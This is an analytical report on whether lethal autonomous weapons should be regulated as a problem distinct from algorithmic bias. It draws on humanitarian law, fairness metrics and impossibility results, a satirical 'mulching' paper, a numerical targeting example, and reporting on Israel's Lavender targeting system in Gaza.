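# Regulating lethal autonomous weapons as a risk distinct from algorithmic bias

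## What autonomous weapons and algorithmic bias are, and how they could differ

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Algorithmic bias is a systematic skew in a system's outputs, often one that makes its errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Both are common worries about artificial intelligence (AI), and an autonomous weapon can raise both because it relies on software to sort what its sensors detect. Governments that regard these weapons mainly as a case of biased software will ask for better data and more testing, while those that see a different kind of problem will want limits on where, when and against whom anyone may use them, or a ban.

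### Autonomous weapons, drones and decision-support systems

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that works by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts elements of a possible international instrument, and the definition above follows the group's draft of December 2025. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS covers any integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can perform all three tasks "without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if a person sets the parameters of the target beforehand. Despite the word "lethal" in the name, it also counts if its users only injure people or destroy objects with it. The GGE agreed on a later version in September 2026. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair explained that this version defines systems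 by what they can do, not by what their makers intended. States have yet to decide whether the eventual instrument will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Armed forces already have weapons that work this way. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), international law professor Aurel Sari describes the Harpy, a flying munition from IAI that attacks radars. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match, or breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting. People compiled the library and set how confident a match must be, but the weapon picks the individual radar. Some much older devices also act without an operator. The UN's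 disarmament office (UNODA), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts mines among the weapons with autonomous functions because a mine, once active, responds to its own trigger.

The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) distinguishes remotely piloted drones from autonomous weapons by who decides to take a life. With a remotely piloted drone, a human operator makes that decision from a distance. The same aircraft can be either type of weapon. A quadcopter is remotely piloted while its operator steers it onto a tank, but it becomes autonomous if new software lets it select among the tanks it detects.

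A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally makes the decision. Sari distinguishes an autonomous weapon from such software, and from a missile that flies to a target someone chose in advance, by its capacity to select a target without human intervention. The GGE's chair drew a similar line. A weapon selects its own target if personnel specify only a category, such as mobile rocket launchers, and the weapon finds the members itself, but not if personnel have picked out the particular enemy formation it strikes. With decision support, however, the person's role may be only a formality. If an officer approves every recommendation after a glance, the officer has legally made the decision, but the software may have determined the outcome.

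### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A gunner may fire at a mortar crew but not at the farmer in the next field. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Bringing down an occupied apartment block to destroy one military supply truck parked beside it would break this rule. The rule of precautions requires an attacker to take steps beforehand, including doing everything feasible to verify the target. In Sari's example, the attacker has to establish that the vehicle on the sensor is a rocket launcher and not an ice-cream van.

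The duty to verify creates a problem unique to weapons that select their own targets. Sari argues that the duty applies to the specific person or object under attack, not to a category. On this view, nobody can complete it when switching the weapon on, because there is no specific target yet, so the machine must do some of the checking. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to machine processes. Sari replies that a strict reading of this position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not accept. Because the disagreement is about who must judge, a more accurate or less biased sensor would not resolve it.

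Diplomats discuss the same question in terms of human judgement and control, meaning how involved people must remain in determining a weapon's use and effects. Under the GGE's draft, such control must be "context-appropriate", but delegations disagree about what that requires. States also have an older instrument, the legal review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the protocol's parties must check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it.

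### Algorithmic bias and where it comes from

UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, uses "bias" to mean any deviation from a standard, whether good or bad, and shows how standards can conflict. A bank's program may predict loan defaults accurately, and so have no statistical bias, yet breach a legal or moral norm because it relies on race, or on an address that stands in for race. Unequal results do not prove bias. If a warehouse job really requires lifting 40 kilograms, a program that tests for exactly that may hire more men than women without using an improper criterion.

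Training data are the most familiar source of bias. Software learns from examples, and weapons developers usually work far from the battlefield, so their examples may not resemble the people and terrain where the weapon will be used. UNIDIR notes that even a difference in soil composition could degrade a system's perception. The labels, which are the answers attached to the training examples, can also introduce bias. Programs that American courts and parole boards used to estimate whether a prisoner would reoffend had learned to predict whether the prisoner would be arrested again. Police watch some groups more closely than others, and the programs' predictions reflected that difference.

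The model itself can also introduce bias. A learning program with few examples relies on assumptions, such as how common a given kind of target is, and a wrong assumption will distort its output even if every example was sound. Bias can also arise when a weapon is used in a setting where it wasn't tested. One that performs well on open ground may behave quite differently in a crowded city. UNIDIR adds the case of a commander who believes a system sorts ships into friend and enemy, when it only sorts them into those inside and outside a perimeter. As a result, the system fires on his own side.

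That commander's mistake is close to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Unlike algorithmic bias, automation bias is a failing of the user and can occur with software that treats every group alike. The GGE's draft accordingly calls on states, in separate clauses, to act against unintended bias, including bias in data sets, and against automation bias. The danger is most obvious with decision-support systems, where a person is supposed to check each recommendation. With an autonomous weapon, nobody checks each target, and the misplaced trust comes earlier, when a commander decides to activate it.

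### Two measures of fairness

Suppose a system flags people as members of some target class. Call the people it flags correctly true positives (TP), those it flags wrongly false positives (FP), and those outside the class whom it rightly leaves alone true negatives (TN). The false positive rate is the share of people outside the class whom the system wrongly places in it:

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

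Precision is the share of flagged people who truly belong to the class:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Under one definition of fairness, a system should have the same false positive rate for groups A and B. Under another, it should have the same precision, which is the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged. Suppose an airport watch list system screens two groups of travellers, each with 100,000 innocent people and 10 wanted ones, and catches all the wanted people. If it also flags 10 innocent people in group A and 100 in group B, the false positive rates are 0.01% and 0.1%. Precision is 10 out of 20 in group A, or 50%, and 10 out of 110 in group B, or about 9%. The false positive rate matters to an innocent traveller because it is her chance of being mistaken for someone else, while a guard who must act on an alert needs to know the precision. A system can be equal on one measure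 and unequal on the other, because precision also depends on how common wanted people are in each group.

### The example of face recognition

Face recognition is the usual example of algorithmic bias, partly because researchers can measure it so well. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. But guessing gender is a different task from recognising an individual, and the larger body of evidence on recognition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

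In 2019 NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers, drawing on its collections of 18.27 million images, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. False positives, or wrong matches between photographs of two different people, varied far more between demographic groups than failures to match two photographs of the same person. NIST reported that false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. It expected the most accurate algorithms to show smaller gaps because they made far fewer errors of any kind.

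NIST still tracks these differences in *FRTE Demographics*. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match overall. It then measures the rate separately by region of birth, age group and sex, and divides the highest group's rate by the lowest. The table, last updated in March 2025, compares people of the same sex, age group and region, since those are the faces a program is most likely to confuse. Bad lighting explains many of the missed matches. False matches persist even with excellent photographs, and NIST names the under-representation of a group in the training images as one possible cause. In slides with data running to 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother reports broad and lasting gains in accuracy but warns that users may keep older algorithms in service.

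Even a small error rate can produce many errors in a large search. If a program compares a face with each of 100,000 stored photographs, a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 yields about three wrong candidates per search. For a group with ten times that rate, a search yields about thirty. The gap between groups in the number of wrong candidates can therefore grow with the size of the collection, although NIST cautions that some search programs work differently and need their own tests.

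People are meant to catch these errors but sometimes fail to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a mistaken face recognition match. Porcha Woodruff, eight months pregnant, was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A better algorithm might have prevented her arrest, as might an officer who compared her with the woman in the footage.

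### Hinton's list, and a reply

In June 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, listed six harms of AI at a conference in Toronto. CTV News listed bias and discrimination first and "battle robots" second, followed by joblessness, echo chambers, existential risk and fake news. Hinton suggested that developers could freeze a biased system, analyse its behaviour and adjust it. His goal was only a system significantly less biased than whatever it replaces. Hemmadi (2023), in *Existential risk of AI is ‘not just science fiction’*, quotes him as calling bias "relatively easy to fix compared to all the other things". For battle robots, by contrast, he suggested a treaty similar to the Geneva Conventions, though he doubted that anyone could stop defence departments from building them.

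Other researchers had already objected to Hinton's priorities. In May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter replied in *No need to wait for the future* to his earlier warnings about machines that might surpass human intelligence. They argued that AI was already making discrimination and misinformation worse, and that talk of imagined catastrophes drew attention away from people AI was harming now. Their argument about attention has some force, but it does little to rank bias above autonomous weapons, which they do not discuss. Autonomous weapons are no longer a future concern either. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armed forces are already using them.

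Hinton's claim that bias is easy to fix can hold for some systems but not others, because his method requires somebody to measure the errors. NIST can measure them for face recognition because it has millions of photographs and knows who is in them. Nobody has a comparable collection for a future battlefield that reliably records who was a fighter. UNIDIR doubts that developers can always get representative data for weapons, and states that they cannot remove every bias.

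An autonomous weapon could meet Hinton's modest goal on bias and still be the kind of weapon he wanted a treaty on. Such weapons often replace frightened soldiers, and, as UNIDIR acknowledges, some researchers have argued that machines could make fairer decisions about force than people under stress.

### Two tests and three positions

This suggests testing any objection to an autonomous weapon by asking whether it would remain if the system erred rarely and equally for every group. The objection that a sensor mistakes the men of one ethnic group for fighters would disappear, but the objections that no person will answer for a wrongful killing and that a machine should never decide to kill would remain. The test requires errors to be rare as well as equal because equal treatment alone does not justify a weapon. Mines, for example, explode under whoever steps on them. An objection that disappears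 once errors become rare, however they are distributed among groups, is about accuracy rather than bias. "Equally" must also refer to a stated measure, such as the false positive rate.

Objections to a weapon also differ in whether they call for repairing the system or limiting its use. Repairs include new training data and a better threshold. The GGE's draft recommends repairing bias, but it also proposes limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. Bias usually calls for repair and other objections for limits, but bias may also call for a limit when repair is impossible. For example, if developers cannot obtain the data to correct a weapon for use in cities, the sensible response may be to keep it out of cities.

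Views on how the two problems relate fall roughly into three groups. The first is that they are separate. Hinton's list implies this, since it gives a technical correction for bias and a treaty for weapons. A government that held this view could negotiate limits on weapons without first settling what makes an algorithm fair.

A second view treats bias as part of the weapons problem. UNIDIR maintains that the algorithms in a weapon are "not qualitatively different" from those elsewhere and can go wrong in the same ways. That is plausible about the software, but the harms are not necessarily alike, since a death, unlike a refused loan, cannot be reversed. Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama brought the subject into the CCW talks with a joint paper, "Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental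 Experts*. In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues that the part of the draft that contains the measures against bias should become legally binding.

The third position treats bias itself as a reason for a ban. UNIDIR leaves room for this, observing that a bias may lead to outcomes "simply too risky to permit" and including a complete ban among regulators' options. The argument is much weaker for weapons such as the Harpy, which targets radars. The Harpy can be inaccurate, but it can hardly discriminate by sex or ethnicity, as critics fear face recognition does. A ban based on bias would most naturally cover anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those designed or used to target people directly, which the ICRC (2026) has proposed to prohibit. To justify a ban on grounds of bias alone, its advocates would have to show that developers cannot reduce the bias to a tolerable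 level and that no narrower limit on use would be enough.

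## A satirical paper on a fair killing system, and a worked targeting example

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire in the form of a computer science case study. In it, Keyes and colleagues remove the bias from an imaginary system that kills people but leave the killing in place. The title recalls *A Modest Proposal*, the 1729 pamphlet in which Jonathan Swift recommended that poor Irish families sell their children as food. Keyes and colleagues mock the idea that an algorithm is ethical once it is fair, accountable and transparent, three standards by which many researchers and technology companies judge such systems.

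### The mulching system and its repairs

The fictional company Logan-Nolan Industries turns elderly people into food, supposedly to address both an ageing population and a shortage of farmland. It starts with volunteers and pays their families, but too few come forward. The company then builds software that searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties. A second program picks out those who look older than 60 in their photographs. Drones patrol until they spot someone on the list, then carry that person to a processing centre. The system comes close to the definition of a LAWS, since it finds, selects and seizes its victims without an operator.

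The researchers in the story first check the software for fairness. They test it on 900 photographs of company employees and their relatives, sorted by race and gender. It flags 44.6% of white cisgender men for mulching but only 0.7% of non-binary people in the Hawaiian and Pacific Islander group. The engineers then add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour. Afterwards, the rates for all thirty combinations of race and gender lie between 41.2% and 56.9%, which the researchers welcome as far fairer. The rate for white cisgender men is unchanged, while every other group's rate has risen to around the same level. If the thirty groups count equally, the average share of people flagged has risen from 9% to about 50%.

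The researchers say they will check whether false positives and false negatives fall evenly across groups, but they report only the share of each group that the software flags, rightly or wrongly. Groups flagged at the same rate can still have different error rates. It is hard to tell whether this mistake is part of the satire.

To add accountability, the researchers introduce two ways to challenge a mistake, since the original system has none. The drone now tells people that the software has selected them and gives them ten seconds to object. Anyone who objects can speak to a human operator, who confirms or reverses the decision. After a killing, the company sends the relatives the serial numbers of the food products that contain the victim and gives them 30 days to appeal. It cannot bring the victim back, but it offers a replacement elderly person at a discount.

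For transparency, the drone also lists the variables behind its decision, such as the number of Facebook friends and birthday cards, with the person's score on each. The company puts up warning signs, gives up its right to sue outside auditors, and opens a website where the public can upload their own photographs and experiment with the model.

Near the end, the researchers concede that a critic might say their approach "ignores whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle". They answer that they are simply researchers, then sit down to eat a plate of the product.

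### What the audit can and cannot detect

The audit works by its own standards. It finds unequal rates, missing appeals and undisclosed criteria, and the company does something about each. But it cannot show that the killing is wrong, because it measures errors against the company's own purpose. It counts a young or popular person whom the drones take by mistake as a false positive, while a lonely woman of 80 is a true positive, so her death counts as a success. Even if the software became perfectly accurate, leaving no errors to distribute unfairly, the drones would still kill her.

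The same gap can appear outside satire. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a face recognition network for surveillance that treats every skin colour alike. Such a network would satisfy a fairness measure and still take away the whole population's privacy.

The satire shows that passing a fairness audit does not make a killing system acceptable, but opponents of autonomous weapons need a separate argument that a weapon which passes one is still unacceptable. Killing pensioners for food is murder whoever does it, and the paper suggests objecting to any such machine, "whether it is driven by an algorithm or a human", while the law of war permits attacks on fighters. The mulching system is still monstrous after it gains an operator with the power to spare people, so human review isn't enough to make a killing system acceptable either.

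### A worked targeting example

An invented military example can show, in numbers, what correcting for bias achieves. Its basic operation is realistic. According to *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), more precise automated targeting would require machine learning, and all the main types of machine learning rely on finding patterns or sorting things into classes.

Suppose an autonomous weapon searches an area where two ethnic groups, A and B, each have 10,000 civilians and 500 fighters. The weapon flags 90% of the fighters, or 450 in each group, and strikes everyone it flags. Assume for simplicity that each strike hits only its target. The weapon's false positive rate is 1% in group A and 4% in group B, so it strikes 100 civilians in A and 400 in B.

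A civilian in group B runs four times the risk of a civilian in group A. This is algorithmic bias in the plainest sense, and an engineer could respond in several ways:

| False positive rates | Civilians struck in A | Civilians struck in B | Total | Civilians as a share of everyone struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1%, B 4% | 100 | 400 | 500 | 36% |
| Both 2.5% | 250 | 250 | 500 | 36% |
| A 1%, B 2.5% | 100 | 250 | 350 | 28% |
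| Both 1% | 100 | 100 | 200 | 18% |

If the engineer sets both rates at 2.5%, the disparity disappears, but the weapon still strikes 500 civilians. The change moves 150 deaths from one group to the other, and an audit that measured only the gap between the groups would count it as a complete success.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this kind of repair "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Their example is a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but requires extra scans. When they can improve detection no further this way, they may still close the remaining gap by marking some white patients as low risk. This helps no Black patient, and some white patients lose the chance of early treatment.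 In the targeting example, an engineer who can lower group B's rate to 2.5% need not raise group A's. Leaving it at 1% would spare 150 people, as the table's third row shows.

Methods that enforce equality between groups can automatically make a weapon worse at recognising some civilians, which no competent engineer would do knowingly. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both reached parity partly by improving results for the worse-off group and partly by degrading them for the better-off one. Fairness reports usually give only the difference in performance between groups, which hides the degradation. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard that every group must meet. For the weapon, this could be a false positive rate of at most 1% in each group.

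With both rates at 1%, the weapon strikes 200 civilians instead of 500, but civilians still make up 18% of the 1,100 people it strikes. This result assumes that the weapon still finds 90% of the fighters. Software of this kind usually gives each person a score, and its developers choose the threshold for flagging someone. Raising that threshold protects more civilians but lets more fighters escape. Lowering group B's error rate without missing more fighters requires better information, such as more representative training data or a better sensor.

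Even if both false positive rates were equal at 1%, a serious objection could remain. To test the case where errors are rare as well as equal, suppose both rates fall to 0.01%. The weapon then strikes one civilian in each group, along with 900 fighters. The complaints about bias and accuracy are now very weak, but the calculation has no bearing on whether a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity, or whether anyone can answer for the two mistaken deaths.

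### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Suppose group B now has only 100 fighters, rather than the same number as group A. Each group still has 10,000 civilians, and the false positive rate is 1% in both. In group A, the weapon strikes 450 fighters and 100 civilians, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, is 82%. In group B, it strikes 90 fighters and 100 civilians, so its precision is 47%. The software has the same error rates in both groups, but more than half of the people it strikes in group B are civilians.

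Researchers worked out the general form of this problem during a dispute about American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white ones to have been labelled "high risk". Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same thing for both races, since similar shares of the Black and white defendants who carried it went on to reoffend. Both were right about the numbers, because ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared precision.

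Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two sides could not both have what they wanted. In the court data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. This share is the base rate, the proportion of a group that truly belongs to the target class. If *p* is the base rate and the false negative rate is the share of true members that the software misses, then in every group:

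False positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

For the weapon, *p* / (1 − *p*) is the number of fighters per civilian, which is 0.05 in group A and 0.01 in group B. The false negative rate is 10%, so the last factor is 0.9. With a precision of 450/550 in group A and 90/190 in group B, the equation gives:

Group A: 0.05 × (100 / 450) × 0.9 = 0.01

Group B: 0.01 × (100 / 90) × 0.9 = 0.01

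Both false positive rates come to 1%, as they should. But if the two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, the right-hand side must differ between them, and so must the false positive rate. To raise precision in group B to 82% while still catching 90% of its fighters, the engineer would have to cut its false positive rate to 0.2%. The weapon would then strike 20 civilians in group B and 100 in group A, and a civilian in A would be five times as likely to be struck as one in B. Even if the weapon found all 100 fighters in group B, a false positive rate of 1% would mean it also struck 100 civilians, so precision could not rise above 50%. Unless the base rates are equal, a weapon that finds any fighters can equalise all these measures only by striking no civilians.

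Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for software that gives each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. The probabilities must be accurate within each group, so that if the software gives some members of group B an 80% chance of being fighters, about 80% of them are. Civilians must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must fighters. All three conditions can hold only if the software predicts perfectly or both groups contain the same proportion of fighters. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to scores from any source, including a panel of officers.

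Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, point to a possible way around these theorems, which treat people's behaviour as fixed. In some settings an institution can change behaviour, and with it the base rates, by adjusting the consequences of a classification, such as the size of a fine. The measures then no longer conflict, though the institution may have to impose different penalties on different groups for the same classification. A tax authority might be able to defend that, but the approach is of little use for weapons, since an army could hardly justify treating people more harshly because of their ethnicity to make its error statistics match.

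A rule that tells states to remove bias from weapons must therefore specify how to measure it. Equal false positive rates seem the better standard of fairness between civilians, but a commander deciding whether to attack also needs to know the weapon's precision, because Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The commander in the example would have good reason to keep the weapon away from group B, even though its error rates show no bias. In a real war, the commander may not know how many fighters live in an area, and so may be unable to calculate the precision.

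The example also raises a problem for *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which recommends regulating the classification algorithm rather than the weapon's outcomes. The algorithm has the same error rates in both groups, and its precision falls from 82% to 47% only because group B contains fewer fighters. Regulators who approved the algorithm based on its error rates would still need to limit where commanders could use it.

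### Whether work on bias is a diversion

In 2018 Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum published an essay called "The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence". They argued that academics and companies had become preoccupied with bias because they could define it mathematically and try to correct it. They observed that many of the most prominent critics of bias had the support of Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology companies. In their view, these critics raised important questions but drew attention away from longer-term ones, and the aim was always to fix a system and "never to use a different system or no system at all".

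Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan take up this concern in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. They write that campaigners often attack a system for discriminating because that argument is easier to make, even if their real objection is that nobody should use the system. This can backfire, since many companies can fairly easily equalise decisions between groups without answering the main objection. An opponent of autonomous weapons whose argument rests on biased sensors takes the same risk. If a manufacturer produces a sensor with equal error rates, that argument fails, and the opponent has not made the case against machines that decide to kill.

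Hiring software offers some evidence that companies benefit in this way. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, reports that vendors of this software advertise the bias audits their products have passed, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether the products can predict job performance. He concedes that the broader claim, that small improvements prevent deeper reform, is hard to test. One of his own examples counts against it. Amazon abandoned a program for screening job applicants after finding that it was biased against women, so work on bias can lead a company to drop a system entirely.

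The most direct reply came in the same month as the essay. In *False Dilemmas*, Raicu compared Powles and Nissenbaum to people who watch houses burn and tell the firefighters to think about urban planning instead. She argued that courts, employers and welfare agencies were already using biased algorithms. She also wrote that "we need to do both", since a person can work to make a tool less harmful while opposing any use of it in certain areas of life.

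The targeting example supports her on one important point. Lowering group B's false positive rate from 4% to 1% spares 300 civilians, all in the group the weapon had misidentified at the highest rate. If an army is going to use the weapon anyway, it would be perverse to withhold that improvement for fear of making the weapon look respectable. The case is weaker for a weapon nobody has built, because a government can still decide against it. Even then, the weapon should be compared with whatever the army would use instead. If its soldiers would kill 600 civilians in the same operation, even the biased weapon would kill fewer.

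Commanders may also use an improved weapon more often. The repaired version strikes 200 civilians per operation, while the original struck 500. If they trusted it enough to use it more than two and a half times as often in similar places, total civilian deaths would rise. Treating bias as the whole problem would then have done harm, though this depends on how commanders respond to the repair.

Another reply to Powles and Nissenbaum is that serious work on fairness already covers the objection they accuse it of missing. There is much truth in this. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they describe into five broad types, which cover harm between individuals and damage to society as a whole as well as unequal performance between groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan likewise insist on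 asking whether to deploy a system before asking how it treats different groups. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) distinguishes legitimacy, which determines whether a system should have power over people at all, from fairness, which concerns how it should exercise that power.

The disagreement is partly about what "fairness" means. If fairness includes legitimacy, the objection to the mulching machine is that it is unfair. But a bias audit still cannot detect that kind of unfairness, so a government that orders one will not learn whether it should have the weapon.

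Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, offers a fuller version of the broad view. He argues that even a perfectly accurate program for predicting crime would be unjust if courts used it to jail defendants before trial. Past discrimination has left Black Americans at higher risk of offending, so accurate predictions would send more of them to jail. In his alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", the first step is to ask whether the differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decisions make that hierarchy worse. The next is to look for reforms. Only the last step is to ask whether an algorithm would help, and sometimes the answer will be to use none.

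Green's method could be used to condemn a weapon that repeatedly exposed an oppressed minority to attack, even if its error rates were equal across groups. But it may not cover every objection to autonomous weapons. When a decision neither reflects a social hierarchy nor makes one worse, Green accepts the usual mathematical tests of fairness. A weapon that killed only enemy soldiers, at the same rate whatever their ethnicity, could meet those conditions and pass the tests, but people who believe that no machine should decide to kill would still object to it.

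## The Lavender targeting system and the case for treating bias as part of the weapons problem

Lavender is software that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected fighters. It is the nearest well-documented counterpart to the imagined weapon that struck civilians in groups A and B. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relies on the same six accounts, so it adds detail but no independent confirmation. According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, outsiders cannot fully verify such claims unless the army gives them access to its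 systems.

### Scores, thresholds and a 20-second check

The officers told Abraham that Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad (PIJ), a smaller armed group. The software picked out characteristics that these men shared, looked for them in everyone else, and scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

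Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred Lavender's likely method from a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or a tool using the same technology. It relied on positive-unlabelled learning. Developers normally supply known examples of both groups, in this case fighters and civilians. In positive-unlabelled learning, they supply suspected fighters and a much larger number of people whose status nobody has confirmed, and the algorithm looks for those who resemble the suspects. This suits an intelligence agency, which keeps files on militants but not on ordinary civilians. However, without a set of confirmed civilians, the agency cannot directly measure the false positive rate.

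The reported error rate measures Lavender's precision. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and concluded that it had correctly identified 90% of them. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. If the 90% rate held for all of them, about 3,700 were marked by mistake.

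The real number of errors may well have been higher. Officers sometimes lowered the threshold, which adds weaker candidates, so a sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one. Before the war, US and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to The Guardian. Even if all 30,000 were among the 37,000 people listed, precision would be only 81%, though PIJ's fighters would close some of the gap to 90%. Abraham also describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", which governed Gaza and employed many civilians. If the staff counted those employees as correct results, the 90% figure overstates the share of fighters on the list.

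An officer still had to approve each target. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each, just long enough to confirm from a voice that the person was a man. At that pace, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and aircraft then bombed the house, usually with unguided bombs. Two officers said the army at first accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect.

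The army disputes much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently and that its procedures require an assessment of civilian harm for each one. The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 talk, in which an army officer described ranking people and setting a threshold. Both accounts of the human check could be true, since the army cited its directives and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

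### A decision-support system, one step from an autonomous weapon

Lavender recommended people as targets and a person decided on each attack, so it is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, accepts this distinction but argues that the problems are similar. Users cannot check how the software reached its result, and they tend to trust it because it seems accurate and unbiased.

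An autonomous weapon that targeted people would have to decide from data who counts as a fighter, as Lavender did. If an army connected Lavender's list to tracking software and an armed drone, and let the drone attack whenever it found a match, the combination would be an autonomous weapon. On the officers' account, this would make little difference to a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. It could matter more to a woman on the list, because no officer would be listening for a male voice and able to remove her.

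### Where bias enters

Bias can enter such a system through its training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who rescue people from fires and collapsed buildings. The source objected that, even if one thinks these workers deserve to die, training the software on their communications makes it more likely to pick other civilians who communicate in similar ways.

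Human Rights Watch adds that Israeli authorities define terrorism broadly and have banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. If developers used similar definitions to label their data, the software would apply them too, though nobody has shown that Lavender's developers did so.

The behaviours used as signs of membership are another source of bias. In a book published in 2021, the commander of Unit 8200 listed features that might raise a person's rating in a similar "target machine", such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses. Fighters may change phones or addresses to avoid surveillance, but families also do so when they have lost their homes. The officers said that Lavender wrongly flagged militants' relatives, police officers, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people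 using a phone that an operative had once owned. These errors fall most heavily on civilians who live with, work near or are related to members of Hamas.

Lowering the threshold makes this worse. One officer said his unit attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets, because commanders shouted for more. He added that when officers defined an operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag civil defence staff and police officers.

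The officers' final check was whether the person on the list was a man. They assumed that the armed wings had no women, so they treated any woman on the list as a mistake. This probably saved some women, but it gave civilian men no protection, because every man passed the check. If a quarter of Gaza's residents were adult men, and all 3,700 people in the earlier estimate were among them, a civilian man's chance of being wrongly on the list would have been about 0.7%, and a civilian woman's, after the check, close to zero. Age seems to have given children only partial protection. One source said that Lavender marked some minors because the system did not require targets to be over 17, though operatives normally were.

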